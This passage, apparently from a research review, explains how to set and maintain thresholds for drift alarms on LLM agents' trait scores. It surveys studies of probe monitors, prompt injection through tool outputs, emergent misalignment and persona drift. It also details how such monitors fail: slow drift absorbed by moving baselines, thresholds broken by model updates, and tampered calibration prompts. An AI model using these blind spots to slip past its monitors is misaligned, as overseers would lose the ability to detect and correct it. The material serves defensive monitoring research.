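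At 5,000 steps a run and 500 tokens a step, 2,995 runs contain about 7.5 billion generated tokens. The runs also have to be independent. Ten attempts at the same task, or ten sessions with the same user, count for less than ten independent runs. The 57 coding sessions collected by Ding and colleagues would be two short of the minimum for a 5% rate even if all were healthy and independent, and they came from only 29 people, so some share a user.

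Calibrating with the minimum of 59 runs gives a high threshold. On average, only 1.7% of healthy runs exceed the highest of 59 peaks, although the operator was willing to accept 5%. With 93 runs, the operator can use the second-highest peak as the threshold. With 372 runs, the number in one of Gao's settings, the operator can use the twelfth-highest, which about 3.2% of healthy runs exceed on average. More calibration runs therefore improve detection because they justify a lower threshold.

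Lasting differences between healthy runs can make the threshold useless even when its false-alarm guarantee holds. In the example used earlier, the averages of healthy runs varied by half the within-run standard deviation, so the most unusual of 59 runs would typically sit about 1.15 within-run standard deviations above the baseline. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25 would climb by about 0.9 per step in that run and reach roughly 4,500 after 5,000 steps. If the threshold were set at that peak, a shift of 0.5 in a typical run would take about 18,000 steps to detect, and the run would end first. Any remedy, such as a better baseline or a larger allowance, has to be applied before calibration.

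### Conformal risk control

A weaker guarantee needs fewer runs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare thresholds that hold with high probability, as above, with thresholds from conformal risk control, which hold on average. In the second method, the operator lowers the threshold as far as possible while

(n/(n + 1)) × (share of calibration runs that exceed it) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

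Here n is the number of healthy calibration runs and ε is the acceptable false-alarm rate. The extra 1/(n + 1) counts the next run as a false alarm. Even if no calibration run exceeds the threshold, n + 1 must be at least 1/ε, so the method needs at least 19 runs for a 5% rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

The average false-alarm rate is taken over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected, but the operator has only one, and it may be unlucky. With 19 runs and the threshold at the highest peak, the true rate averages 5%, but it has a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. In the example with 100 runs, conformal risk control allows the threshold to be set at the fifth-highest peak, 17.6, instead of at 19.8. With independent scores, this reduces the mean delay in detecting a shift of 0.5 from 76 steps to 67, but the probability that the true false-alarm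 rate exceeds 5% rises from 3.7% to 44%.

*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which detects hidden signals in generated text, shows the same difference. Its threshold is the highest of 512 peaks, each taken over a group of outputs without the signal. Averaged over possible sets of 512 peaks, the probability that a new group without the signal exceeds the threshold is at most 1/513, or 0.19%. For this particular threshold, the 95% confidence limit on that probability is about 0.58%.

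The table compares the two guarantees. The last two columns show the CUSUM threshold and the mean delay for a shift of 0.5, assuming independent, normally distributed scores, an allowance of 0.25 and runs of 5,000 steps.

| Per-run false-alarm rate | Runs needed, 95% confidence | Runs needed, average guarantee | CUSUM threshold | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 19 | 17.7 | 67 |
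| 1% | 299 | 99 | 20.9 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 | 25.5 | 99 |

Under these favourable assumptions, tightening the limit from 5% to 0.1% adds only 32 steps of delay. The main difficulty is collecting calibration data, because the operator needs about 50 times as many healthy runs to certify the result.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of threshold on a simple monitor that fires as soon as one safety score falls below the threshold. In one experiment, a separate model scored each step of Claude Haiku 4.5's and Mistral-7B's solutions to mathematics problems. In others, safety classifiers scored conversations in which people had tried to obtain harmful answers. False-alarm rates stayed within the allowed limits, and the average guarantee gave somewhat higher detection on the mathematics problems. Detection depended heavily on the quality of the score. At a false-alarm rate near 30%,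 monitors based on the separate model caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while monitors based on Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half.

The same method can instead limit missed detections if the operator calibrates on unsafe cases and accepts whatever false-alarm rate results. For a drift alarm, this would require runs with confirmed drift.

### Calibrated alarms on agents

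*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of a CUSUM with a threshold calibrated per run. Its alarm is designed to detect impending failure in an agent that operates a desktop computer. The alarm combines signals such as the number of output tokens, changes on the screen, and phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning, but uses no activations. The agent completed 290 of 361 tasks. Kumar and colleagues fitted the detector on some of the successful runs and set the threshold on others, with 95% confidence.

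| Intended limit | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught | Median steps between alarm and end of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

They then repeated the procedure 200 times, each time randomly splitting the successful runs into sets for fitting, calibration and testing. The false-alarm rate on the test runs exceeded the 5% limit in 2.0% of repetitions, the 10% limit in 4.5% and the 20% limit in 6.5%, close to the intended 5% of repetitions. Detection rates were three to five percentage points lower than in the table.

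The runs were short, with a median of 10 steps for successes and a maximum of 100, so the experiment doesn't show how the method performs over thousands of steps. Run length also accounts for part of CURA's detection rate. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones on average. An alarm that fired after a fixed number of steps caught 34% of failures at the 10% limit, compared with 41% for CURA in the repeated splits. A long healthy run also gives any detector more chances to fire, so the calibration runs for a drift alarm should be about as long as the runs it will monitor.

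Sadhuka and colleagues tested their procedure on six datasets of mathematics and general questions, with two tool-using agents and one reasoning model. A separate verifier scored each action. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, with a deliberately loose limit of 40%, they compared four rules:

| Rule | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier score, threshold equal to the limit | 60% | 84% |
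| Verifier score, threshold from sorted peaks | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated likelihood ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated likelihood ratio, threshold from sorted peaks | 31% | 78% |

Setting the threshold from the sorted peaks kept false alarms within the limit for both detectors. Setting it from the variant of Ville's inequality produced slightly more false alarms than the limit allowed, probably because the likelihood ratio was only an estimate. A few hundred calibration runs were enough for good results.

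The likelihood ratio accumulates evidence over the whole run, while the verifier score reflects only the latest assessment. Sadhuka and colleagues found that accumulating evidence let them stop failing runs earlier. Schirmer and colleagues tested the same method as a comparison and found that it raised alarms later than a simple limit on the score. The two groups used different verifiers for most tasks and measured delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged delay only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late in a run looks slower.

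Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several suspicious tokens in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested this on probes that score every token, requiring 1, 16 or 64 consecutive scores above a threshold that was reset each time to give a 5% false-alarm rate. Requiring more scores allowed a lower threshold, so more tokens exceeded it before the failure. But the first alarm came no earlier, because it had to wait for all 16 or 64 high scores.

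### Gao's audit of four activation monitors

Gao used sorted peaks to calibrate the four kinds of monitor described earlier. He fixed each threshold before the test, with 95% confidence, for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Unit that counts as one alarm | Healthy units for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | One request | 69 |
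| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output | One case, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether an agent will fail a browser task | One task template | 23 |

In each setting, Gao compared a text-only monitor, a probe on activations, and a combination of the two. The text monitor for Models Under Pressure used the words in the request. The other text monitors also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model that read the same text. Each pair of figures in the next table gives the false-alarm rate on the test cases, then the share of positive cases caught.

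| Setting and monitor | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.8% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
| Models Under Pressure, activations | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Models Under Pressure, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| LASR, text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
| LASR, activations | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
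| LASR, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the last token | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, mean activations | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

Activations helped in the two settings without an agent. At the 5% limit, the combined monitor caught 26.5 percentage points more high-stakes requests than the text monitor (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and 10.6 points more refusals (7.5 to 13.9). At the 10% limit, the gain shrank to 7.6 points for high-stakes requests, which could be due to chance, and to 4.1 points for refusals. Some requests in the refusal test also appeared in the training data, but the gain at the 5% limit was still 8.3 points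 on the 762 that did not.

These gains show that the particular text monitors could be improved, not that activations contain information missing from the text. As Gao notes, the model computes its activations from that text, so an ideal reader of the same text could predict at least as well. Even the combined monitors missed his preset standard of catching 80% of positive cases at both limits.

The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 could miss all 38 positive cases at the 5% limit because the AUROC and the alarm depend on different comparisons. The AUROC weights every pairing of a safe and an unsafe attempt equally, and the unsafe attempt scored higher in 92% of them. A strict alarm detects only unsafe attempts that outscore the most extreme safe ones. Here the threshold was the second-highest of 100 peak scores, each taken over all the safe attempts at one case, and no unsafe attempt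 in the test exceeded it.

The other AgentDojo monitors had the opposite problem at the 10% limit, with false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. For the activation monitor, calibration had put the rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been 0.17%. The two sets must therefore have differed, and a larger calibration set of the same kind would not have fixed that.

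The browser setting had 23 healthy task templates for calibration, but limiting false alarms to 10% required 29, and limiting them to 5% required 59. Gao therefore set no finite threshold, although the probe ranked cases fairly well, and did not count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

False alarms can also cluster in one kind of task, which an overall rate doesn't show. At the 5% limit in AgentDojo, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack. The false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks, compared with 2.7% overall. An operator who runs coding and customer-service agents under one threshold could likewise find that nearly all the false alarms come from one type of agent.

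Gao also trained the refusal probe specifically to separate cases at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Similar training for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao ran these experiments after seeing the test results, so they are only suggestive.

The audit has one author, and its agent experiments are small. Finding no false alarms in 75 AgentDojo cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.8%. Detecting two of 38 positive cases is compatible with a true detection rate between 0.6% and 17.8%. Gao had planned to use at least 40 positive cases. The two settings without an agent are retrospective, since he had seen earlier results on those benchmarks.

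Treating ten attempts as one case suits a system that retries tasks, but most agents attempt a task once. When Gao recalculated the results with only the first attempt at each case, the share of positive cases the text monitor caught at the 5% limit rose from 5% to 36%, though only 14 positive cases remained. None of the monitors tracked a trait over a long run, so we can't tell from the audit what share of drifting runs a calibrated alarm would catch.

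## When does a threshold that was once correct stop working?

A threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only while scores from healthy runs have the same distribution as in the runs used to set it. New work, longer contexts, stored memory or a model update can change the mean of healthy scores, their spread, or the direction along which the trait varies. The table shows the effect of each change on the CUSUM used earlier, with an allowance of 0.25, a threshold of 20.9 and runs of 5,000 steps. It assumes independent scores and uses the original standard deviation as the unit.

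| Change since calibration | Healthy runs with a false alarm | Mean delay for a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 80 steps |
| Healthy mean rises by 0.1 | 26% | 59 steps |
| Healthy mean falls by 0.1 | 0.02% | 125 steps |
| Spread grows by 20% | 17% | 78 steps |
| Trait direction turns by 30° | 1% | 106 steps |

The last row assumes that healthy scores stay the same and that drift follows the new direction, so the old direction registers only 87% of it (the cosine of 30°). An operator would soon notice a rise in the mean or the spread because there would be more false alarms. A fall in the mean or a change in direction only delays the alarm, which is much harder to notice.

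### New tasks and tools

When the mix of work changes, the mean and spread of healthy scores change too, even if the model and the direction stay the same. In the earlier example, healthy coding steps averaged 1.08 and documentation steps 1.32. If documentation grows from 10% to 30% of steps, the overall mean rises by 0.37 standard deviations and the spread grows by a quarter. On a direction where drift raises the score, a CUSUM with one baseline for all steps would then give a false alarm after about 130 steps on average.

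Separate baselines for each kind of step prevent this, but a newly added tool has no baseline yet. The operator would see false alarms cluster in runs that use the new tool, or no alarms at all if the tool moves scores in the healthy direction. When calibration and test tasks differed, Gao's AgentDojo monitors had false-alarm rates near 20%, although he intended 10%.

### Longer contexts and compaction

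If scores change with position in the context, a run longer than any calibration run will reach positions with no baseline. Both the mean and the spread could be wrong there, and false alarms would cluster late in the longest runs. Some of Kramár and colleagues' misuse probes worked on short prompts but failed on very long ones, which suggests that short calibration runs are a poor guide to long ones. Plotting alarms against context length would reveal the problem.

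Compaction could make the healthy mean jump. Ding and colleagues found that compaction barely changed models' manner, so a jump in the score at that moment more likely reflects the shorter context than a change of character. The agent's software records when compaction happens, so the operator can compare each step with healthy steps that came equally soon after a compaction.

### Accumulated history and memory

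A long history can also change what a direction measures, even though the model's weights stay the same. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B using the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" in answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. It then put a conversation about AI consciousness into the model's context and took the readings again.

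The direction still separated true from false answers to the general questions. For questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. This happened even though Lampinen and colleagues had chosen a direction that still worked when the model was told to give the opposite of every true answer. The effect was similar whether the model had taken part in the conversation or only read a script, but much weaker when the context was a science-fiction story presented as fiction.

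These readings measured factuality on single answer words, not a trait averaged over an agent's steps. If trait directions behave the same way, a score could stay normal after the model's character has changed, and correcting the score's mean or spread wouldn't help.

Some agents also save notes from one run and load them into the next. Calibration runs that started with empty notes may not represent an agent that has collected notes for months. The mean score of healthy runs could shift gradually as notes build up, raising the false-alarm rate over weeks even if the model and its tools stay the same. The calibration procedure also requires independent runs, and runs that share notes aren't independent. These effects on trait scores are inferred and have not been measured.

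### Updated and fine-tuned models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, updated the models, and tested the unchanged probes again. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The 12 kinds of update were forms of either quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, or LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. With six layers and five training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 cases.

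Quantisation alone did little harm. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of the 840 quantisation cases, compared with 43% of cases after LoRA and 54% after LoRA on a model already quantised to four bits. About one in seven fine-tuned cases ended with an AUROC below 0.70, but none of the cases with quantisation alone did.

Losses also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57% of personal-information probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of probes that separated unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. The choice of updates may explain part of this gap, since two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning trained models to handle personal information differently. In a smaller check of 12 cases, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030. Trait scores also come from generated text, so they may be among the more fragile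 measurements.

The information usually survived the update. In 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried realignment, a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment met Duan's standard in all of them, which was to recover half the lost AUROC or exceed 0.70. The standard is lenient, but the personal-information probes returned to an AUROC of about 0.86, the same as before the update.

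AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe can keep its AUROC while its false-alarm rate changes substantially. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones, and replaced each model with a publicly released successor. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and every probe would have passed Duan's criteria.

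False alarms rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. A change between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct had the opposite effect. False alarms fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%, and an operator would have seen only that the monitor raised fewer alarms.

Nine of the ten increases came from updates to base models, whereas agents normally run on instruction-tuned ones. Four late steps in training chat models changed the rate by less than a quarter. But the base-model tests also used a different input format, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update. Changing only the type of GPU made almost no difference.

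Changes in the mean and spread of harmless scores explained most of the change in the false-alarm rate. In 63 tests whose predictions Shire and Kim had recorded beforehand, estimates based on both matched the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for estimates based on the mean alone. Realignment did not reliably return the rate to its target. One form of the realignment map left the rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13.

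### How far trait directions move

Moskvoretskii and colleagues give the best evidence on trait directions themselves. They followed the directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They could first extract directions after 0.22% of pretraining, when the cosine similarity with the direction at the end of pretraining was about 0.3, an angle of more than 70°. The similarity then rose steadily, with the directions moving most early on and little towards the end. In Apertus-8B, whose first available checkpoint came later in training, the directions moved less.

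Even the early directions still steered OLMo's finished chat model, but that doesn't show that their scores keep the same mean or spread. Activation lengths also varied so much during pretraining that the researchers rescaled their steering to compensate. An alarm on raw dot products would need a similar correction, because longer activations produce larger scores even if the direction doesn't change.

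Operators deal mostly with later changes to a model, such as distillation (training it on another model's outputs) and instruction tuning. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that safety directions turned by 30° to 35° under distillation and by as little as 17° under instruction tuning. The old probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 in the four cases with the largest turns. The size of the turn didn't predict the change in AUC, so the angle alone is a poor test of whether an old direction still works.

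Differences in method can also make a direction appear to have moved. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the "evil" direction separately from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and the three directions had cosine similarities below 0.5 within the same model. Changing the judge that filtered the answers made much less difference, with similarities of at least 0.93. Comparing directions before and after an update requires the same prompts and enough samples, since Scherbakov and colleagues found that small samples alone can produce similarities below 0.5.

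### Monitoring rules moved to other models

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested what happens when a whole monitoring rule is moved from one model to another. The rule's signals were measures of answer quality, not trait projections. They included accuracy, agreement between repeated answers, and coherence (no contradictions between consecutive reasoning steps). The models answered questions over 100 turns about a changing situation, such as the stock in several warehouses.

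With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns, even when the questions stayed equally hard. The dialogues meant to represent normal operation therefore contained the failure the monitor should detect. In most configurations, no threshold on accuracy could keep false alarms to 5%. The other signals gave little warning. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy fell.

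In a second set of dialogues, a correct summary of the situation replaced the history, which kept accuracy high and left only planned changes in difficulty to detect. The CUSUM rule on accuracy, carried over unchanged from GPT-4o-mini, caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. A limit on coherence, also carried over unchanged, caught 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but it also fired in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues whose difficulty never changed. An alarm from this limit was almost uninformative on Llama, because it fired in 61% of drifting dialogues and 50% of stationary ones.

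CUSUM detected drift poorly partly because it could not fire before turn 40. A later analysis removed this limit by comparing accuracy with the first 30 turns of each dialogue. With thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini, it caught 13 of 18 drifting dialogues on that model and gave no false alarms in 12 stationary ones. With the same thresholds on Llama, it caught 14 of 18 but gave three false alarms. The samples are small, but the results fit Shire and Kim's finding that a threshold's false-alarm rate can change on a new model even when the signal remains useful.

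### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline comes from healthy runs recorded before deployment. If new work raises the healthy mean by 0.5 standard deviations, the CUSUM in the opening table fires after about 80 steps, just as it would for drift of the same size.

A moving baseline follows the run instead:

m_t = γz_t + (1 − γ)m_{t−1}

The test then uses z_t − m_{t−1}, the difference between the new score and the baseline so far. The constant γ sets the length of the baseline's memory, roughly 1/γ steps. After a sudden shift of 0.5, the difference shrinks as the baseline catches up. With γ = 0.01, it falls below the allowance of 0.25 after 69 steps. Ignoring noise, the sum has reached only 7.7 by then, far below the threshold of 20.9. The test therefore raises no alarm, which is correct if new work caused the shift but a missed detection if drift did.

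Slow drift is even easier to miss. If the mean rises by β per step, the difference between the mean and the moving baseline settles at β/γ, and the sum tends to rise only if β/γ exceeds the allowance k. A moving baseline therefore absorbs any drift slower than kγ per step. The slow drift described earlier rises by 0.0005 standard deviations per step, so with γ = 0.01 the difference never exceeds 0.05 standard deviations.

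With a longer memory (γ = 0.001), the alarm detects the slow drift about 1,130 steps after it starts, compared with 790 for a fixed baseline. But the same setting also gives a false alarm about 90 steps after the change in work. If harmless new work and drift have the same effect on the score, no value of γ will make the alarm respond only to the drift.

Shire and Kim tested a related kind of moving reference. After an update, they set the threshold at the same percentile of recent traffic scores as before, without knowing which prompts were harmful. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the threshold rose too. On one of their two datasets, the probe then caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts, compared with at least 35% when stored harmless prompts set the threshold. At a harmful share of 25%, it caught 5% or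 less.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-supported remedy is to reset the threshold after every update, using stored healthy examples. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with each updated model and set a new threshold from the results. In all nine tests, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target (for example, 0.98% instead of 1%). Resetting the threshold didn't always restore detection. After the Mistral-7B update with the largest increase in false alarms, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before.

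A quick check can estimate the new false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of the stored prompts' scores. In tests across 156 combinations of update and layer, it flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC flagged 2%. The quick check also cleared 90% of the remaining cases.

The stored examples need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold rose so far that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

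A drift alarm scores text the agent writes, so stored prompts alone are not enough to recalibrate it after a model update. Running old transcripts through the updated model is a quick first check, but it measures the new model's projections on text the old model wrote. A valid threshold needs fresh calibration runs by the updated model. The operator must also judge the new model's behaviour separately, because recalibration uses whatever character the update produced as the healthy baseline.

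### Remedies that remain proposals

An operator can use a moving baseline but limit how far it can move from a frozen reference. With a limit of 0.5 standard deviations and an allowance of 0.25, any lasting rise of more than 0.75 eventually triggers the alarm, however slowly it develops. Smaller changes can still go undetected. In the earlier example, where the averages of healthy runs varied by half the within-run standard deviation, the sum would tend to rise in about 7% of healthy runs, compared with 31% under a fixed baseline. There appears to be no published test of this design on trait scores.

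Fixed test prompts avoid the problem of changing work because their subject stays the same. A program could periodically ask a copy of the session the same questions, as Ding and colleagues did, and score the answers. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, readings were normal on general questions but reversed on questions about the topic under discussion, so a test with only general questions would have missed the change. The test should therefore include questions related to the trait and to the agent's current work, with a baseline from healthy sessions of similar length.

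Pooling scores from many runs could show that the baseline has moved. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* calculates that a single 20-turn average can reliably reveal a fall in accuracy from 0.8 only if the fall is at least 0.24, but averages pooled over 18 dialogues can reveal a fall of 0.05. If trait scores shift in every run from the day a new tool arrives, the tool is probably the cause. A shift in only one run is more likely to be drift. Pooling can't distinguish a baseline change from drift after a model update, because the update can change both the baseline and the model's character in every run on the same day.

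## What does an alarm tell the operator, and what should follow it?

An alarm means that a trait score has moved further from its baseline than it does in nearly all healthy runs, but the agent may have done nothing wrong. In experiments on chat models, scores correlate only moderately with harmful answers. If drift is rare, most alarms are also false, even when the threshold is set correctly. The first response should therefore do little harm to a healthy run, and an operator should test any automatic correction before relying on it.

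### What a shifted score says about behaviour

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested trait scores as an early warning in *Persona Vectors*. They used system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They took each score at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, and a judge model then rated the trait in the answer. Scores and ratings correlated strongly across all prompts, mostly because of differences between types of prompt, and more weakly among prompts of the same type.

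Mixing prompt types can greatly inflate a correlation. Suppose scores and ratings each have a standard deviation of 1 within each of two prompt types and correlate there at 0.3, and the two types' means differ by 3 on both measures. The correlation across all prompts is then (1.5² + 0.3)/(1.5² + 1) = 0.78. An agent usually keeps one system prompt for the whole run, so the weaker, within-type correlation is probably the better guide for a drift alarm. *Neural Transparency* (2025) also found that scores rise with the level of a trait written into the system prompt, but this too compares different instructions.

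Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with ten questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and recorded the mean Assistant Axis score of each answer. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests, such as one for ransomware strategies, and measured how often the model's answer was harmful. The further the first answer scored from the Assistant, the higher the rate of harmful answers on the next turn tended to be, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. The score therefore accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate.

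A low score shows that the model has left its usual character, but not which character replaced it. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often. Chats that opened near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm. Both findings come from two-turn chats in which a system prompt assigned the role, so they may not hold for an agent that drifts during its work.

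An agent's choices matter more than its tone. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5-7B and had the model play six economic games. In one of them, the Dictator Game, the model decides how much of $100 to give another player. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both the amount given and the score a judge assigned to the answer. Prompts that encouraged self-interest produced about the same scores as no prompt. An alarm on this direction might therefore miss a model that becomes more selfish.

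Steering along the direction also changed the model's choices, raising the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55. But the choices sometimes didn't match the wording. In a game about compensating another player for a past loss, the strongest steering tripled the altruism rating but raised the offer by only half. Steering along a forgiveness direction made the answers sound more forgiving in every game, but made the choices less forgiving in several. The model wrote about rebuilding trust and then sent a cautious sum of about $30. A trait score averages over all the generated text, so it could also follow the explanation more closely than the decision.

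In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's personal habits, such as skimming novels, and then a professional task to which the habits were irrelevant. In 105 scenarios selected to provoke the effect, eight models changed 38% to 83% of the critical tool settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. A model might, for instance, choose quick validation instead of a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. In Llama 3.3 70B, the memories moved activations in the same direction as explicit instructions to act on the bias. They measured this at the single token that set the value, and averaging over a 500-token step would heavily dilute such a signal.

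### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common drift is:

share of real alarms = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of runs that drift, D is the share of drifting runs that the alarm detects, and F is the per-run false-positive rate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs drift, the alarm detects 70% of them, and the operator holds the false-positive rate to 1%. The alarm fires in 7 drifting runs and about 100 healthy ones, so only 7 of about 107 alarms are real.

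| Change to the example | Real alarms | All alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 107 | 6.5% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 10 | 110 | 9.1% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 7 | 17 | 41% |
| 100 of 10,000 runs drift | 70 | 169 | 41% |

Detecting every drifting run would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct, because healthy runs would still produce 100 alarms. Even so, an alarm raises the probability of drift in a run from 0.1% to 6.5%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.03%.

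No one has published the share of deployed agent runs that drift, and the figure depends on what counts as drift. Ding and colleagues found a change of manner in Qwen 3 32B in all 57 sessions. If such a change counts, most runs drift, and most alarms are correct but matter little in practice. Drift towards harmful conduct is presumably much rarer. A threshold set on ordinary sessions allows for their usual change of manner, so the alarm fires only on larger departures.

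### Several traits at once

An operator may want to monitor several traits, since one score can't separate the angel from the demon, but each additional alarm can raise the combined false-positive rate, which is the share of healthy runs that trigger at least one alarm. If ten traits each have a per-run false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 10%. It is 1% if the same healthy runs trigger all ten alarms, 10% if no healthy run triggers more than one, and 9.6% if the alarms are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). At 10%, the 9,990 healthy runs in the example produce about 1,000 false alarms.

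Dividing the budget among the traits fixes this. If each trait has a rate of 0.1%, the combined rate can't exceed 1%, however the traits are related. The CUSUM used earlier then takes an average of 99 steps to detect a shift of 0.5 in one trait, up from 80. The bigger drawback is the extra calibration, because certifying a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 healthy runs instead of the 299 needed for 1%.

The operator can avoid most of that burden by treating the highest of the ten CUSUM values as a single statistic. A run's peak is then the highest value any trait reaches, and 299 such peaks are enough to set a threshold for the combined 1% rate. This calibration also accounts for any correlation between the traits. The delay is again about 99 steps if the traits are independent, but correlation can allow a lower threshold and a shorter delay.

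Adding up the scores works best when many traits drift in the same direction. Suppose the monitor adds ten independent standardised scores, divides by √10 to keep the standard deviation at 1, and applies a CUSUM to the result. A shift of 0.5 in one trait moves the combined score by only 0.16, and even a CUSUM designed for a shift of that size takes about 620 steps to detect it. If all ten traits shift by 0.5, the same test raises an alarm after about 37 steps, compared with about 50 for the first of the ten separate tests. Simple addition also fails if one trait rises while another falls by the same amount.

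Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, learned the combination from labelled examples. They studied models during fine-tuning, when training on a narrow subject such as bad medical advice can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects. They projected activations onto seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of human correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each saved version of the model, they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts and recorded how much each projection had changed since training began. They then used a regression model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes.

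The monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous versions and flagged 2.0% of safe ones across 468 saved versions from unseen fine-tuning datasets. The full profile was necessary because two Llama models with about the same value on one weighted combination of the traits gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time, even though that combination explained 78.6% of the variance in the changes. Harmless fine-tuning also moved the scores considerably.

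This is an easier problem than monitoring an agent, because every version of the model read the same prompts, so subject matter couldn't vary. Nghiem and colleagues also had hundreds of labelled versions to learn from, while the operator of a drift alarm would have few or no confirmed examples of drift.

### Possible responses

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Effect if the drift is real |
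|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Almost none | The agent continues as before |
| Run a second check | One more assessment | Confirms the drift but doesn't correct it |
| Ask a person to review | Minutes of attention | A person decides, perhaps after further actions |
| Restore the instructions | Possible distraction from the task | May restore the agent's manner |
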